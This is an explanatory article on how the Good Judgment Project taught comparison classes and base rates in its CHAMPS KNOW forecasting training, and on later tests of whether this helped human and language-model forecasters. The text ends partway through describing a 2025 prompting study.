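# Comparison classes in the Good Judgment Project's CHAMPS KNOW forecasting training

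## What forecasters were taught about comparison classes, 2011–2015

CHAMPS KNOW is an acronym for ten forecasting guidelines. The Good Judgment Project, a research team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers at the University of Pennsylvania, taught them to volunteers during a forecasting tournament the US intelligence community sponsored from 2011 to 2015. The C stands for comparison classes, also called reference classes. A comparison class is a set of past cases similar enough to the current one that their outcomes are informative about it. The base rate is the share of those cases in which the outcome occurred. To estimate whether a ceasefire will last six months, for instance, a forecaster can look up earlier ceasefires and count how many lasted that long.

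### The tournament and its scoring

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency that serves the US intelligence services, sponsored the tournament. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate daily probabilities on questions such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. The tournament had four rounds between September 2011 and May 2015 (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016, *Developing expert political judgment*). Each year the project's forecasters chose which of 100 to 150 questions to answer, and could revise their answers as often as they liked. In the first two years, questions stayed open for an average of 102 days (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*).

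IARPA wanted teams to beat the plain average of a crowd's forecasts by 20% in the first year and by 50% in the fourth. Tetlock (2015) recalled in *Edge Master Class 2015* that the Good Judgment Project passed the fourth-year target in its first year. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) attributed the project's success to better recruits, training, teamwork, prediction markets and, above all, the algorithms that combined the forecasts. Trained forecasters did about 10% better than untrained ones, while the algorithms added a further 35% over a plain average, so the project's success is weak evidence about comparison classes in particular.

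All the teams tried to lower their Brier scores. A Brier score adds up the squared differences between the forecast and the outcome for each possible answer to a question. On a yes-or-no question, a forecast of probability p scores 2(1 − p)² if the event occurs and 2p² if it doesn't. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 when it is right and 1.62 when it is wrong, and a forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2, the worst possible. The project averaged each person's score over days and questions. Because people picked their own questions, and some were much harder than others, the researchers also computed standardized Brier scores, which compare a forecaster with others on the same question.

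Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is q and reports p, the expected score is 2[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²], which is lowest when p equals q. If all the forecaster knows is that the event happened in 20% of similar cases, reporting 20% gives an expected score of 0.32. Reporting 0% because the event probably won't happen gives 0.40, and reporting 50% because the outcome is uncertain gives 0.50.

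### Where the idea came from

A forecast that takes the outside view is based on the record of similar cases, while one that takes the inside view is based on the particulars of the case. Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues illustrate the difference in *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales* with two answers to a 2019 question about whether North Korea would launch a medium-range or longer missile that summer. One forecaster reasoned about Kim Jong Un's need for attention. Another noted that the last such launch had been in 2017, which a forecaster can use to estimate how often launches happen.

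People tend to prefer the first kind of answer, and the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed how strong this preference is in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They gave 114 psychology graduate students a personality sketch of Tom W., a tidy-minded man with a taste for corny puns, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group had estimated that humanities and education had about three times as many graduate students. The students had a low opinion of the personality tests behind the sketch, but their rankings still followed Tom's resemblance to the typical student of each field almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.97) and correlated negatively with the size of the fields (−0.65).

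In another experiment, Kahneman and Tversky stated the base rate outright, telling one group that a set of descriptions came from 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and another that it came from 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. By Bayes' rule, the odds that a description belongs to an engineer are the prior odds multiplied by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more often the description would fit an engineer than a lawyer. This ratio is the same for both groups, so the second group's odds should have been (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or 5.44, times the first group's. The average answers were 50% and 55%, so the odds differed by a factor of about 1.2. People used the base rate correctly when they had no description, but both groups said 50% when given a description that fitted either profession equally well. Psychologists now call this base-rate neglect, and Chang and colleagues cite the paper as a source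 for the project's lesson on comparison classes.

A remedy followed four years later. Kahneman and Tversky (1977), in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the US Defense Department's research agency, contrasted an "internal approach" to prediction with an "external approach". These correspond to the inside and outside views. The report lays out a procedure for bringing them together:

1. Select a comparison class for which you know the spread of outcomes, or can estimate it with some confidence.
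2. Estimate the average outcome in the class and how widely outcomes vary.
3. Make an intuitive estimate from what you know about the particular case.
4. Judge how well people can predict outcomes of this type, as a correlation between predictions and results.
5. Pull the intuitive estimate towards the class average, keeping only the fraction of the distance that the correlation justifies.

The report's worked example is a publisher who expects a book to sell 12,000 copies when books in its category average 4,000. He thinks he could pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time. Guessing would get 50%, so the report rescales his success rate to 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and uses that as a rough correlation. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800. The publisher should forecast 4,000 for every book if he has no predictive ability, and should stick to 12,000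 only if he has perfect foresight.

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically tested this procedure. They also thought some problems were essentially unique, such as forecasting when someone would find an effective cure for leukemia, and that the expert could then rely only on the details of the case. In other cases they suggested changing the question. For example, the costs of two development projects in different technologies may be impossible to compare, but the percentages by which they overrun their budgets are much easier to compare.

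### From CHAMP to CHAMPS KNOW

The Good Judgment Project turned this research into a lesson that took less than an hour. In year 1, it randomly assigned forecasters to probability training, a separate lesson in building scenarios, or no training. Mellers and colleagues, who cover the first two years, write that the probability lesson taught people to consider comparison classes, average estimates from sources such as polls and expert panels, extrapolate trends, and watch for errors such as overconfidence and base-rate neglect. Its acronym was then CHAMP. The project merged the two lessons in year 2. In year 3, it rewrote the guidelines after watching its best forecasters and added four guidelines on politics. Chang and colleagues give the guidelines from before and after the rewrite.

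| Letter | CHAMP, year 1 | CHAMPS KNOW, year 3 |
|---|---|---|
| C | Comparison classes | Comparison classes |
| H | Historical trends | Hunt for the right information |
| A | Averaging | Adjust and update forecasts when appropriate |
| M | Mathematical models | Mathematical and statistical models |
| P | Predictable biases | Post-mortem analysis |
| S | | Select the right questions to answer |
| K | | Know the power players and what they want |
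| N | | Norms and protocols that institutions follow |
| O | | Other perspectives to take into account |
| W | | Wildcards, including accidents and other rare shocks |

Only C and M kept their meaning. The A, for example, changed from averaging several estimates to revising one's own. In year 4, the project also changed the S to advice about how much effort to give each question. Pooled results from the four years therefore combine several somewhat different courses, though all of them covered comparison classes.

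The guideline, as reprinted by Karvetski and colleagues, reads: "Provide relevant classes and calculate base-rates." It refers to classes in the plural but doesn't specify whether forecasters should calculate the base rates before or after studying the case. Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner (2015) gave fuller advice in *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters*, the appendix to their book *Superforecasting*. They tell readers to balance the two views and to ask, "How often do things of this sort happen in situations of this sort?" They accept claims of uniqueness less readily than Kahneman and Tversky do. They consider uniqueness a matter of degree and say the best forecasters look for comparison classes even for the hunt for the warlord Joseph Kony or a Greek government's standoff with its creditors.

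Econlib's *Outside First* (2015) quotes an example from the main text of the book that makes the order explicit. To estimate how likely it is that the Renzetti family owns a pet, a good forecaster first ignores the details about the family and finds out what share of American households have pets, which is about 62%. The forecaster then uses the details to adjust that figure up or down.

The argument for starting with the base rate is psychological, since Bayes' rule gives the same answer whichever number you write down first. Kahneman and Tversky warned in 1977 that people who start from one number and adjust usually end up too close to where they started. If so, it seems better to end up too close to a real frequency than to a first impression. Econlib goes further and argues that most people would forecast better if they gave up the news and used base rates alone. This treats most people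 like the publisher with no predictive ability. It may be good advice for many of us, but a well-informed person who followed it would ignore what they know about the case.

### From a count to a probability

Applying the advice to a tournament question takes more work than applying it to the pet example. The forecaster has to define the event and its deadline before choosing comparison classes. "Conflict between China and its neighbours", for example, could mean a diplomatic protest or a war, which have very different base rates.

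Forecasters choosing a comparison class must trade off the amount of data against similarity to the case at hand, which Kahneman and Tversky illustrated with books. A new novel could be compared with all hardcover novels, books on the same topic, or earlier books by the same author. The broadest class has the most data, but many of its members have little in common with the new novel. The author's own books are the closest match, but there may be only three of them, and the new one could easily do better or worse than all three. Kahneman and Tversky leaned towards using books on the same topic. They offered no general rule for choosing a class, and one seems hard to formulate.

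When a comparison class is small, a single case can change the base rate considerably. Suppose a forecaster divides five years into 15 four-month periods and finds the event in three of them, for a base rate of 20%. Finding it in one more period or one fewer would have made the rate 27% or 13%. This is a good reason to use several classes and compare the results. If a broad class gives 15% and a narrow one 25%, an estimate near 20% is defensible. If they give 2% and 60%, the estimate depends mostly on the choice of class. Mellers and colleagues thought this part of the training might help most soon after a question opened, before much news had come in.

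The base rate then has to fit the question's time span. If the chance is the same every day, the probability of at least one event over a time t is 1 − (1 − b)^(t/T), where b is the base rate and T is the period it refers to. An event that occurs in 20% of four-month periods therefore has a 49% chance of occurring in a year, not 60%, and a little over 5% in a month. Forecasters in the tournament seem to have been prone to forgetting this. In a comment under the Econlib piece, one participant recalled easy gains on questions about wars starting within a few months, which others often put at 10 to 20% and the commenter put at 1 to 3%. This is one person's recollection, and it may be selective because people tend to remember their successes.

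Adjusting for the case at hand is easiest in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. If a piece of news is twice as likely to appear when the event is coming as when it isn't, the first number doubles, so the odds become 2 to 4 and the probability 33%. News that is half as likely to appear when the event is coming would give odds of 0.5 to 4, or 11%. The hard part is judging how much more or less likely the news is when the event is coming. Tetlock and Gardner report that the best forecasters often make small moves, such as from 60% to 65%. That move corresponds to news that is only about 1.24 times as likely when the event is coming, which is probably about right for most headlines.

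Forecasters also risk counting the same fact twice. A forecaster who narrows the class from all disputed waters to those where fishing crews are often arrested has already taken the arrests into account, so raising the estimate again because of them would be a mistake.

Finally, when a question asks whether something will happen by a deadline, the estimate should usually fall as days pass without it happening, because less time remains. How fast it should fall depends on the event. The constant-chance formula works reasonably well for accidents and skirmishes, but not for a scheduled election result or treaty signing, which isn't expected before its set date.

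### The China Sea question

A question from the first year shows how the process works and how it can go wrong. On 1 September 2011, IARPA's forecasters were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would turn deadly by 31 December. Mellers and colleagues report that the project's best forecasters started at roughly 20%, the base rate for such events over four months, and gradually lowered their estimates.

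By 11 December, 20 days of the 122-day window remained and there had been no deaths. Assuming a constant daily chance, the probability was 1 − 0.8^(20/122), or about 3.6%. Odds give the same answer. The first 102 days were certain to pass quietly if no clash was coming, but had only about a 15% chance of doing so if a clash was going to happen in the window. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 0.15 gives 0.15 to 4, or about 3.6%.

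That day a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death with a shard of glass after the coast guard caught him fishing illegally.

The event happened, so every forecaster who had put it below 50% scored badly, and those with the lowest estimates scored worst. Somebody who stayed at 20% throughout would have scored 1.28. Somebody who followed the formula down would have started with a daily score of 1.28 and finished at 1.86, averaging about 1.55. The project's trained teams averaged 1.44, worse than the 1.31 averaged by untrained people working alone. Constant forecasts of 15% and 19%, respectively, would have earned the same scores. This is consistent with the trained teams having lowered their estimates more as the weeks passed, as the method recommends, and having scored worse as a result.

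The killing counts only slightly against the method. A 20% forecast implies that the event will happen in one window out of five, and events with a 3.6% chance happen about once in 28 tries. The next forecaster should add the killing to the count, which would change it from 3 periods out of 15 to 4 out of 16 and raise the base rate from 20% to 25%, a sensible adjustment for a single incident.

Suppose the 20% rate were right and clashes fell on random dates. Over many such windows, the falling forecast would average about 0.31 and the constant 20% forecast 0.32, an advantage so small that one late stabbing can easily hide it. In a window with no clash, the falling forecast scores about 0.03 and the constant one 0.08. In a window with a clash, the falling forecast does worse than the constant one, and the gap grows the later the clash comes. A forecaster who had said 80% from the start would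 have looked brilliant in December 2011, with a score of 0.08, but would average 1.04 over the long run, roughly twice as bad as answering 50% to everything.

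## Whether the training improved accuracy, 2011–2016

The training improved accuracy. In each of the tournament's four years, people randomly assigned to take it scored 6 to 12% better than people assigned to go without. It's much less clear how much of the improvement came from comparison classes, because the project never randomly assigned people to versions of the lesson that differed only in whether they taught comparison classes.

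### The randomized experiment

Mellers and colleagues ran the experiment for the first two years. In year 1 they randomly assigned 1,593 volunteers to nine groups of about 177. Each group received probability training, scenario training or no training. Scenario training taught people to question assumptions and imagine different outcomes. Each type of training took about 45 minutes. Group members worked alone, alone but able to see the spread of other people's forecasts, or in online teams of up to 25.

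In year 2 the researchers dropped scenario training and put slightly more than 200 people into each of four groups: trained or untrained, working alone or in a team. They randomly assigned the people who had taken scenario training to the trained or untrained groups. Some "untrained" forecasters had therefore received useful training the year before, which would make the year 2 training look less effective than it was.

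The two years produced 199 questions with known answers, 85 in the first and 114 in the second. In year 1, forecasters given probability training were more accurate than those given scenario training (p = .026), who were more accurate than those given no training (p < .001). In year 2, trained forecasters were again more accurate than untrained ones (p < .001). The results held under two other scoring rules, one that penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score and one that penalizes them less.

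The table gives average Brier scores without training and with probability training, for questions that stayed open at least a month. Lower scores are better.

| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, alone | 0.44 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.36 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
| Year 1, alone, seeing others' forecasts | 0.42 → 0.36 | 0.39 → 0.34 | 0.30 → 0.23 |
| Year 1, teams | 0.42 → 0.35 | 0.33 → 0.30 | 0.22 → 0.19 |
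| Year 2, alone | 0.46 → 0.42 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.26 → 0.24 |
| Year 2, teams | 0.38 → 0.40 | 0.32 → 0.28 | 0.16 → 0.16 |

Training improved accuracy modestly. In year 1, untrained forecasters working alone improved by 0.13 between the first week and the last, about three times the gain from training at any point.

If comparison classes accounted for most of the benefit of training, training should have helped most in the first week. That pattern is hard to see in the results. Across the five groups, the average gain was about 0.04 in the first week, 0.04 in the middle and 0.03 at the end. In the first week of year 2, the trained teams did slightly worse than the untrained ones.

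### Calibration and resolution

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is how well forecasts separate events that happen from events that don't. A forecaster who gives the overall base rate for every question can be perfectly calibrated but have no resolution.

The Brier score combines the two. Sort a set of N forecasts into groups that share the same stated probability. If group k has n_k forecasts at probability f_k, the event happened in a share o_k of them, and the overall share is o, then on a yes-or-no question

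Brier score = 2 × [ Σ n_k(f_k − o_k)²/N − Σ n_k(o_k − o)²/N + o(1 − o) ].

The first term is calibration error, the second is resolution, and the third depends only on how often the events happen. (The 2 puts the formula on the tournament's scale of 0 to 2.)

Suppose 20 of 100 events happen. A forecaster who says 20% every time has no calibration error and no resolution, and gets a Brier score of 0.32. Another forecaster divides the questions into two comparison classes of 50, with base rates of 4% and 36%, and forecasts those rates. Calibration is still perfect, but the resolution term rises to 0.16², or 0.0256, and the score improves to 0.27. Good use of comparison classes should therefore help both calibration and resolution, provided the forecaster finds classes whose rates differ.

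Mellers and colleagues found that training improved both calibration and resolution. In both years, the calibration gains were only just significant, while the resolution gains were clear (p < .001). Every group was overconfident, and the untrained groups were more so. Forecasts of 100% did worst, and those made in the first fifth of the time a question was open were right only about 70% of the time.

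Among people working alone, training roughly halved overconfidence, and nearly two-thirds of the reduction came from lower confidence. In *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017) used three years of data on 344 questions to compare how sure people were of the answer they thought most likely with how often it was right. Untrained people were 64.9% sure and right 60.7% of the time, while trained people were 63.5% sure and right 61.5% of the time.

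The lesson warned about overconfidence and included a quiz in which people rated their confidence in their answers and then learned how accurate they had been. The quiz could have produced much of this gain even if nobody looked up a base rate.

### Four years of results

Chang and colleagues followed the experiment through all four years. Their main comparison covers forecasters who worked alone and attempted more than 30 questions in a year.

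| Year | Untrained | Probability training | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 (152 people) | 0.38 (119 people) | 10% |
| 2 | 0.39 (194 people) | 0.34 (205 people) | 12% |
| 3 | 0.34 (116 people) | 0.32 (97 people) | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 (131 people) | 0.35 (102 people) | 7% |

Chang and colleagues report in their abstract that training improved accuracy by 6 to 11%, which leaves out the 12% improvement in year 2. In the text, they also swap the two groups' year 4 figures, so training appears to have reduced accuracy. The raw scores confirm that the figures in the table are correct.

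Trained and untrained forecasters' scores overlapped a lot. If the standardized scores were roughly bell-shaped, a randomly chosen trained forecaster would have beaten a randomly chosen untrained one between 58% and 66% of the time, depending on the year. That's a good result for an hour of training.

The gains were smaller after the project expanded CHAMP into CHAMPS KNOW in year 3. The questions and forecasters also changed, so this doesn't show that the longer course was worse, but there's no sign that the extra guidelines helped. The gains were less certain for newcomers. Trained newcomers beat untrained ones by 10%, 3% and 7% in years 2 to 4, but none of these differences was significant on its own (p = .07, .30 and .06). All three were in the same direction, so chance is unlikely to explain them together. Returning forecasters showed larger gains, 13% in year 2 and 9% in year 3, but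 these may partly reflect who chose to return.

The 30-question threshold is a subtler problem, because dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less comparable if training affects who stays active. Training seems to have had this effect in year 1, when Mellers and colleagues found that trained forecasters attempted fewer questions. If the solo groups began at the average size of 177, about 86% of the untrained people passed the threshold, compared with 67% of those with probability training. The trained people who remained may therefore have been keener, on average, than the untrained people who remained. But Mellers and colleagues' year 1 analysis covered nearly all 1,593 volunteers and still found a clear effect, so the threshold can't explain the whole result.

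Both groups were unusual. Volunteers needed a bachelor's degree and had to complete about two hours of tests to join. Almost two-thirds had some postgraduate training, and 83% were men. They received a flat payment regardless of accuracy, so most presumably took part because they enjoyed it. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reported that 743 of the forecasters studied were above average in intelligence and political knowledge. This selection doesn't bias the comparison between trained and untrained volunteers, but people who are less interested in forecasting might benefit less from the training. Within the sample, the benefit didn't depend much on ability. Chang and colleagues found no significant interaction between training and cognitive ability after year 1.

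The experiment did not test professional intelligence analysts, the people the sponsor most wanted to help. Chang and colleagues suggest in a footnote that base rates should have made analysts more cautious before the 2003 invasion of Iraq. About 13% of all countries, and about 17% of those in the Middle East, had nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, yet the agencies judged it highly probable that Iraq had weapons programs. The example is a reasonable warning against near-certainty, but it also shows how easy it is to use a comparison class that doesn't fit the question. Chang and colleagues call for the rate at which countries acquire such weapons over a given period, then count the countries that already have them.

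### Which part of the training helped

The comparison with scenario training comes closest to testing the lesson's content. Scenario training taught the acronym QUEST: question views, use plausible scenarios, explore assumptions, consider several assumptions, and take heed of biases. The project modelled it on training that intelligence agencies already used. In Chang and colleagues' year 1 sample, scenario training improved scores by 11% and probability training by 10%. If a lesson without comparison classes works just as well, perhaps any sensible hour spent thinking about forecasting would improve accuracy as much.

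The results were different in the larger sample, where Mellers and colleagues compared the two lessons across three ways of working and three stages of the time a question was open. Probability training had the better average score in eight of the nine comparisons and tied in the ninth. Some of the biggest differences were among people who worked in teams or could see others' forecasts, and Chang and colleagues' comparison leaves out both groups. Probability training was probably somewhat better than the other lesson, which also produced much of the same improvement over no training.

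Even the comparison between probability training and scenario training doesn't isolate the effect of teaching comparison classes. Scenario training also warned people against overpredicting change, which is close to telling them that the base rate of change is low. Probability training covered more than comparison classes, so its edge could have come from another part of the lesson.

Trained people also revised their forecasts more often. In year 1 they made 1.58 forecasts per question, against 1.35 for untrained people. In year 3 the figures were 4.27 and 1.90, but the difference was not quite significant (p = .06), so a few very active people probably account for much of it. Trained forecasters concentrated their forecasts on fewer questions rather than making more overall.

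Chang and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the training's effect on accuracy came from trained forecasters making more forecasts per question. The extra forecasts accounted for 0.02 of the 0.12 difference in standardized Brier scores in year 1, and 0.02 of the 0.09 difference in year 3. This indirect effect wasn't significant in year 2 or year 4, although Chang and colleagues write in their discussion that the pattern held in three of the four years.

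Mellers and colleagues addressed the same problem with regressions for years 1 and 2 that controlled for the date of each person's first forecast and the number of forecasts per question. Probability training still predicted better scores in both years (p < .001), so frequent revision explains at most part of the benefit. The training may itself have taught people to revise often, since the lesson covered how to update on new evidence. Any benefit from revision has little to do with choosing a comparison class.

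A later reanalysis gives the strongest reason to doubt the obvious story about base rates. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, fitted a statistical model to forecasts made 30 days before each question was settled. They recoded the questions so that "yes" always meant a change from the status quo, which happened about 19% of the time. The model separates three things:

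- bias, a consistent tendency to put the chance of change too high or too low
- information, the extent to which forecasts vary with what eventually happens
- noise, variation in forecasts that has nothing to do with the outcome

Trained and untrained people working alone overestimated the chance of change by almost the same amount. Bias on the model's scale was 0.46 without training and 0.45 with it. Information was 0.34 in both groups. Noise fell from 0.91 to 0.70 with training, which accounted for 6.2 percentage points of a 7-point improvement in the Brier score.

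On average, the trained forecasters overestimated change barely less than untrained ones. One would expect a larger difference if the lesson had taught people how rarely things change, because a forecaster who starts from a low base rate should overestimate change less.

Comparison classes could still have reduced noise. Two people who look up the same count start from the same number, whereas without it one might have guessed 20% and the other 50%. Satopää and colleagues find this plausible but warn that the explanation is after the fact, because the project had expected the training to work by reducing bias. They also suggest that training gave people a finer sense of what probabilities mean, such as the difference between 90% and 95%. Averaging several estimates would reduce noise too. Because their model counts overconfidence as noise, their result may partly be the same effect that Moore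 and colleagues found.

### The year 4 check boxes

The only direct evidence on individual guidelines comes from year 4, when the project asked trained forecasters to tick which of the ten they had used in each written explanation. They could tick more than one. Chang and colleagues compared 6,714 explanations from trained people working alone with 6,622 from untrained people, who were not asked to tick guidelines. The scores are standardized, and lower scores mean greater accuracy.

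| Guideline ticked | Explanations | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 580 | 0.17 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | 453 | 0.26 |
| Select the right level of effort | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | 1,506 | 0.36 |
| Hunt for the right information | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Wildcards | 400 | 0.40 |
| Adjust and update | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Norms and protocols | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | 531 | 0.63 |
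| Post-mortem analysis | 88 | 1.04 |
| At least one guideline | 4,627 | 0.42 |
| None | 2,087 | 0.37 |
| Untrained forecasters | 6,622 | 0.49 |

When Chang and colleagues analysed all ten guidelines together, comparison classes (C) was the only guideline significantly linked to better scores (F = 12.28, p < .001). This result would remain significant after correction for testing ten guidelines. Post-mortems and other perspectives were significantly linked to worse scores.

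The link is weak despite the low p-value. The published figures imply that scores for single forecasts had a standard deviation of about 1.8 after allowing for the guidelines. The 0.25 gap between C explanations and ticked explanations in general is therefore about a seventh of a standard deviation, and a gap that small can be highly statistically significant in a sample of thousands of explanations.

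Chang and colleagues note that their analysis assumed the thousands of explanations were independent. They weren't, because each person wrote many of them and everyone who answered a question faced the same outcome. If the writers were 76% of the 102 trained people in the main comparison, fewer than 80 people wrote an average of over 80 explanations each. The result for C would no longer be significant at the usual 5% level if this clustering made the true variance a little more than three times what the analysis assumed. That's quite possible if a few good forecasters did most of the ticking.

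Forecasters also chose for themselves when to use comparison classes. They may have ticked C when a useful count was easy to find, and those may be questions on which a careful person can easily beat the crowd. They may also have ticked it more often as a question's closing date approached, when forecasts are generally better. Post-mortems had a terrible average score, which Chang and colleagues think arose because people usually write them after a forecast has gone wrong. That average isn't evidence that reviewing your mistakes makes you a worse forecaster. The ticks are also self-reports, so they can't show whether a person found a sensible class or counted correctly.

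The scale is also puzzling, because standardized scores should average about zero and every figure in the table is well above that. The figures can't be ordinary Brier scores either, because scores between 0 and 2 can't vary as much as the analysis implies. They may be high because people tended to write explanations when they first answered a question, and early forecasts are worse than the average over a question's life. Comparisons within the table may still be sound, but the figures can't be converted into a percentage improvement.

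Even taken at face value, the check boxes leave most of the training's benefit unexplained. The trained explanations averaged about 0.40, against 0.49 for the untrained ones. Without the 580 that cited comparison classes, the trained average would have been about 0.43, which keeps roughly three-quarters of the advantage. Trained people did better than untrained ones even when they ticked no boxes. Some of them may have used base rates without saying so, but the check boxes can't show whether they did.

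Chang and colleagues call comparison classes (C) the most significant contributor to accuracy, but say "it would be going too far" to conclude that the other guidelines played no role, since the project designed them to work together. The training's purpose was to win the tournament, and they recommend that future studies test each guideline separately.

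## Later tests of comparison classes on people and AI forecasters, 2017–2026

Forecasters who mention comparison classes when they explain their forecasts tend to be somewhat more accurate. Telling forecasters to use them seems to improve accuracy much less, at least when the forecasters are AI models. Both findings come from research that didn't rely on people to report their own methods, which was the main weakness of the year 4 check boxes.

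### What forecasters wrote

Karvetski and colleagues looked for comparison classes in forecasters' rationales, the explanations people wrote when they submitted a forecast. They trained a text classifier to search the rationales because there were tens of thousands of them.

The researchers began with 100 questions from a tournament IARPA ran in 2019 and picked two rationales for each, one with a comparison class and one without. Because people often use comparison classes to forecast commodity prices, a classifier could have treated words like "gold" or "crude" as signs of a comparison class. Pairing the rationales by question prevented this. The researchers then fitted a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to the counts of common words. The most informative words referred to time ("year", "last"), data ("average", "highest") and comparison ("below", "than"). The classifier's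 score, from 0 to 1, estimates the probability that a rationale contains a comparison class.

To check the classifier, one of the researchers graded more than 300 other rationales by hand, from 0 for no comparison class to 3 for a clear one. The grades correlated with the classifier's scores at 0.52, which is respectable for a model that only counts words but leaves nearly three-quarters of the variation in the grades unexplained. A rationale that mentions last year's average price could score highly even if its writer never counted any similar cases.

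Karvetski and colleagues first applied the classifier to the 2019 tournament, using 27,507 rationales from 485 workers from the crowdworking site Mechanical Turk. They measured accuracy by comparing each forecast with the tournament's consensus forecast for the same question and day. People with higher average classifier scores tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.18. Accuracy also correlated with the number of words in a rationale (0.12) and with a measure of how far the writer weighed conflicting views (0.20).

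The link was stronger in the Good Judgment Project's own data, with a correlation of 0.32, the highest of any language measure in the study. Those data covered 69,263 rationales and 1,948 forecaster-years (one person taking part in one year). In year 4 the researchers could also compare the classifier with the check boxes. The classifier's scores correlated with accuracy at 0.33, and the boxes at 0.15. The two measures correlated with each other at only 0.29, so at least one of them poorly measures what forecasters did.

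A correlation of 0.18 accounts for about 3% of the differences in accuracy between people, and one of 0.32 for about 10%. Some of even that may reflect effort, because people who write more also have more chances to mention a comparison class. In the 2019 data, the correlation between the classifier's score and the length of the rationale was above 0.70. Taking it as 0.70, the correlation with accuracy among people who write equally long rationales would be

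(0.18 − 0.12 × 0.70) / √[(1 − 0.12²)(1 − 0.70²)] ≈ 0.14.

The 0.32 correlation has a different problem. About 13% of the forecaster-years belong to superforecasters, whom the project had selected for their accuracy and put in elite teams. They wrote the longest rationales and had the best scores. If they also mentioned comparison classes more often, their other advantages, such as talent or good teammates, would raise the correlation.

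Training seems to have barely increased people's use of comparison classes. Among rationales of equal length, it raised the classifier's score by 0.02. If the scores are accurate probabilities, that is one extra comparison class in every 50 rationales. Trained people also wrote about 16 more words, and including the effect of that extra length brings the increase to about one in 28. Karvetski and colleagues describe this as a strong increase, which is hard to reconcile with such a small difference.

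An increase that small can't explain much of the benefit of training. In year 4, trained people working alone had an average Brier score 0.03 better than untrained people. If comparison classes in one extra rationale out of 28 produced the whole gain, each would have had to improve a forecast's score by about 0.8, which is more than the untrained average of 0.38. The true increase could be larger, because the classifier is crude and people can use a base rate without writing it down. But even if it were five times as large, each extra comparison class would have had to improve the score by about 0.17.

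A side experiment in year 4 also suggests that people can learn to write in the approved style without forecasting much better. The project randomly assigned about 2,000 forecasters to expect to be judged on their accuracy, on how well their rationales followed the CHAMPS KNOW guidelines, or on both. Judging people on the guidelines raised the classifier's score by 0.02, as much as training did, and added about 21 words to each rationale. But it was associated with an improvement in accuracy of only 0.04 standard deviations, compared with 0.09 for training.

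Pavel Atanasov and colleagues' "human forest" method shows more directly which classes people choose. Forecasters build comparison classes from a database of past cases. For example, someone forecasting whether a vaccine trial will succeed might select all vaccine trials, narrow them to those at the same stage, and read off the success rate. Each choice resembles a branch in a decision tree, and pooling several people's answers resembles a random forest. The database does the counting, but the forecaster still has to judge which features of a case matter.

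### Giving the instruction to language models

Experiments on language models can be much cleaner than those on people, because a researcher can put the same question to the same model twice and change only the prompt. Human forecasters can choose which questions to answer and may lose interest halfway through the year. But models may already use base rates without being told to, so an instruction that doesn't improve a model's forecasts could still help a person.

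The studies in this section use a version of the Brier score that runs from 0 to 1 on yes-or-no questions. The figures below are twice the studies' own, to match the tournament's scale.

In an early test, a language model forecast less accurately when it was told to consider base rates first. In *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) tested PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022, on questions from a prediction market in which Google employees traded a virtual currency. On 78 questions open on 1 August 2022, PaLM 2 scored 0.244 (lower is better) when simply asked for a probability and 0.312 when told to first consider how often similar events happen. The employees' market scored 0.267.

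PaLM 2 tended to give low probabilities when asked for a bare answer, and most of the events didn't happen. Pratt and colleagues suspected that this was why the plain prompt did well. If so, any strategy that raised the forecasts would look harmful. This is a good explanation for the results of some other strategies, but not for those of the base-rate strategy. On events that happened, the base-rate strategy scored 0.91 and the plain prompt 0.68 (lower is better), equivalent to constant forecasts of about 33% and 42%. On events that didn't happen, the two scored almost the same. When the researchers weighted both kinds of event equally, the base-rate strategy had the worst score of all.

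The scores imply that only about 20 of the 78 events happened, so a few badly wrong forecasts could have produced much of the gap. The gap was smaller on a second set of questions, where the plain prompt scored 0.212 and the base-rate strategy 0.247. PaLM 2 also had to generate the base rates from its training, and a wrong or invented base rate is a poor starting point for a forecast.

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, including Tetlock and Mellers, ran a larger and more careful test in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025). They gave 100 yes-or-no questions to four models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B. The questions resolved in December 2024, months after the models' training data ended. The control prompt was a request for a probability from 0% to 100% in a specified format. The researchers also tested 37 prompts that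 reworded the control or added to it, with changes ranging from step-by-step reasoning to the offer of a tip.

Three of the prompts covered base rates. "Base Rate First" was very close to the project's later advice. The model had to give the historical frequency of similar events, then consider the details and adjust it. "Frequency-Based Reasoning" had the model answer the question "Out of 100 similar cases, in how many would the event occur?" "Multiple Reference Classes" had it come up with several classes, estimate a probability for each, and weight them by how informative they were.

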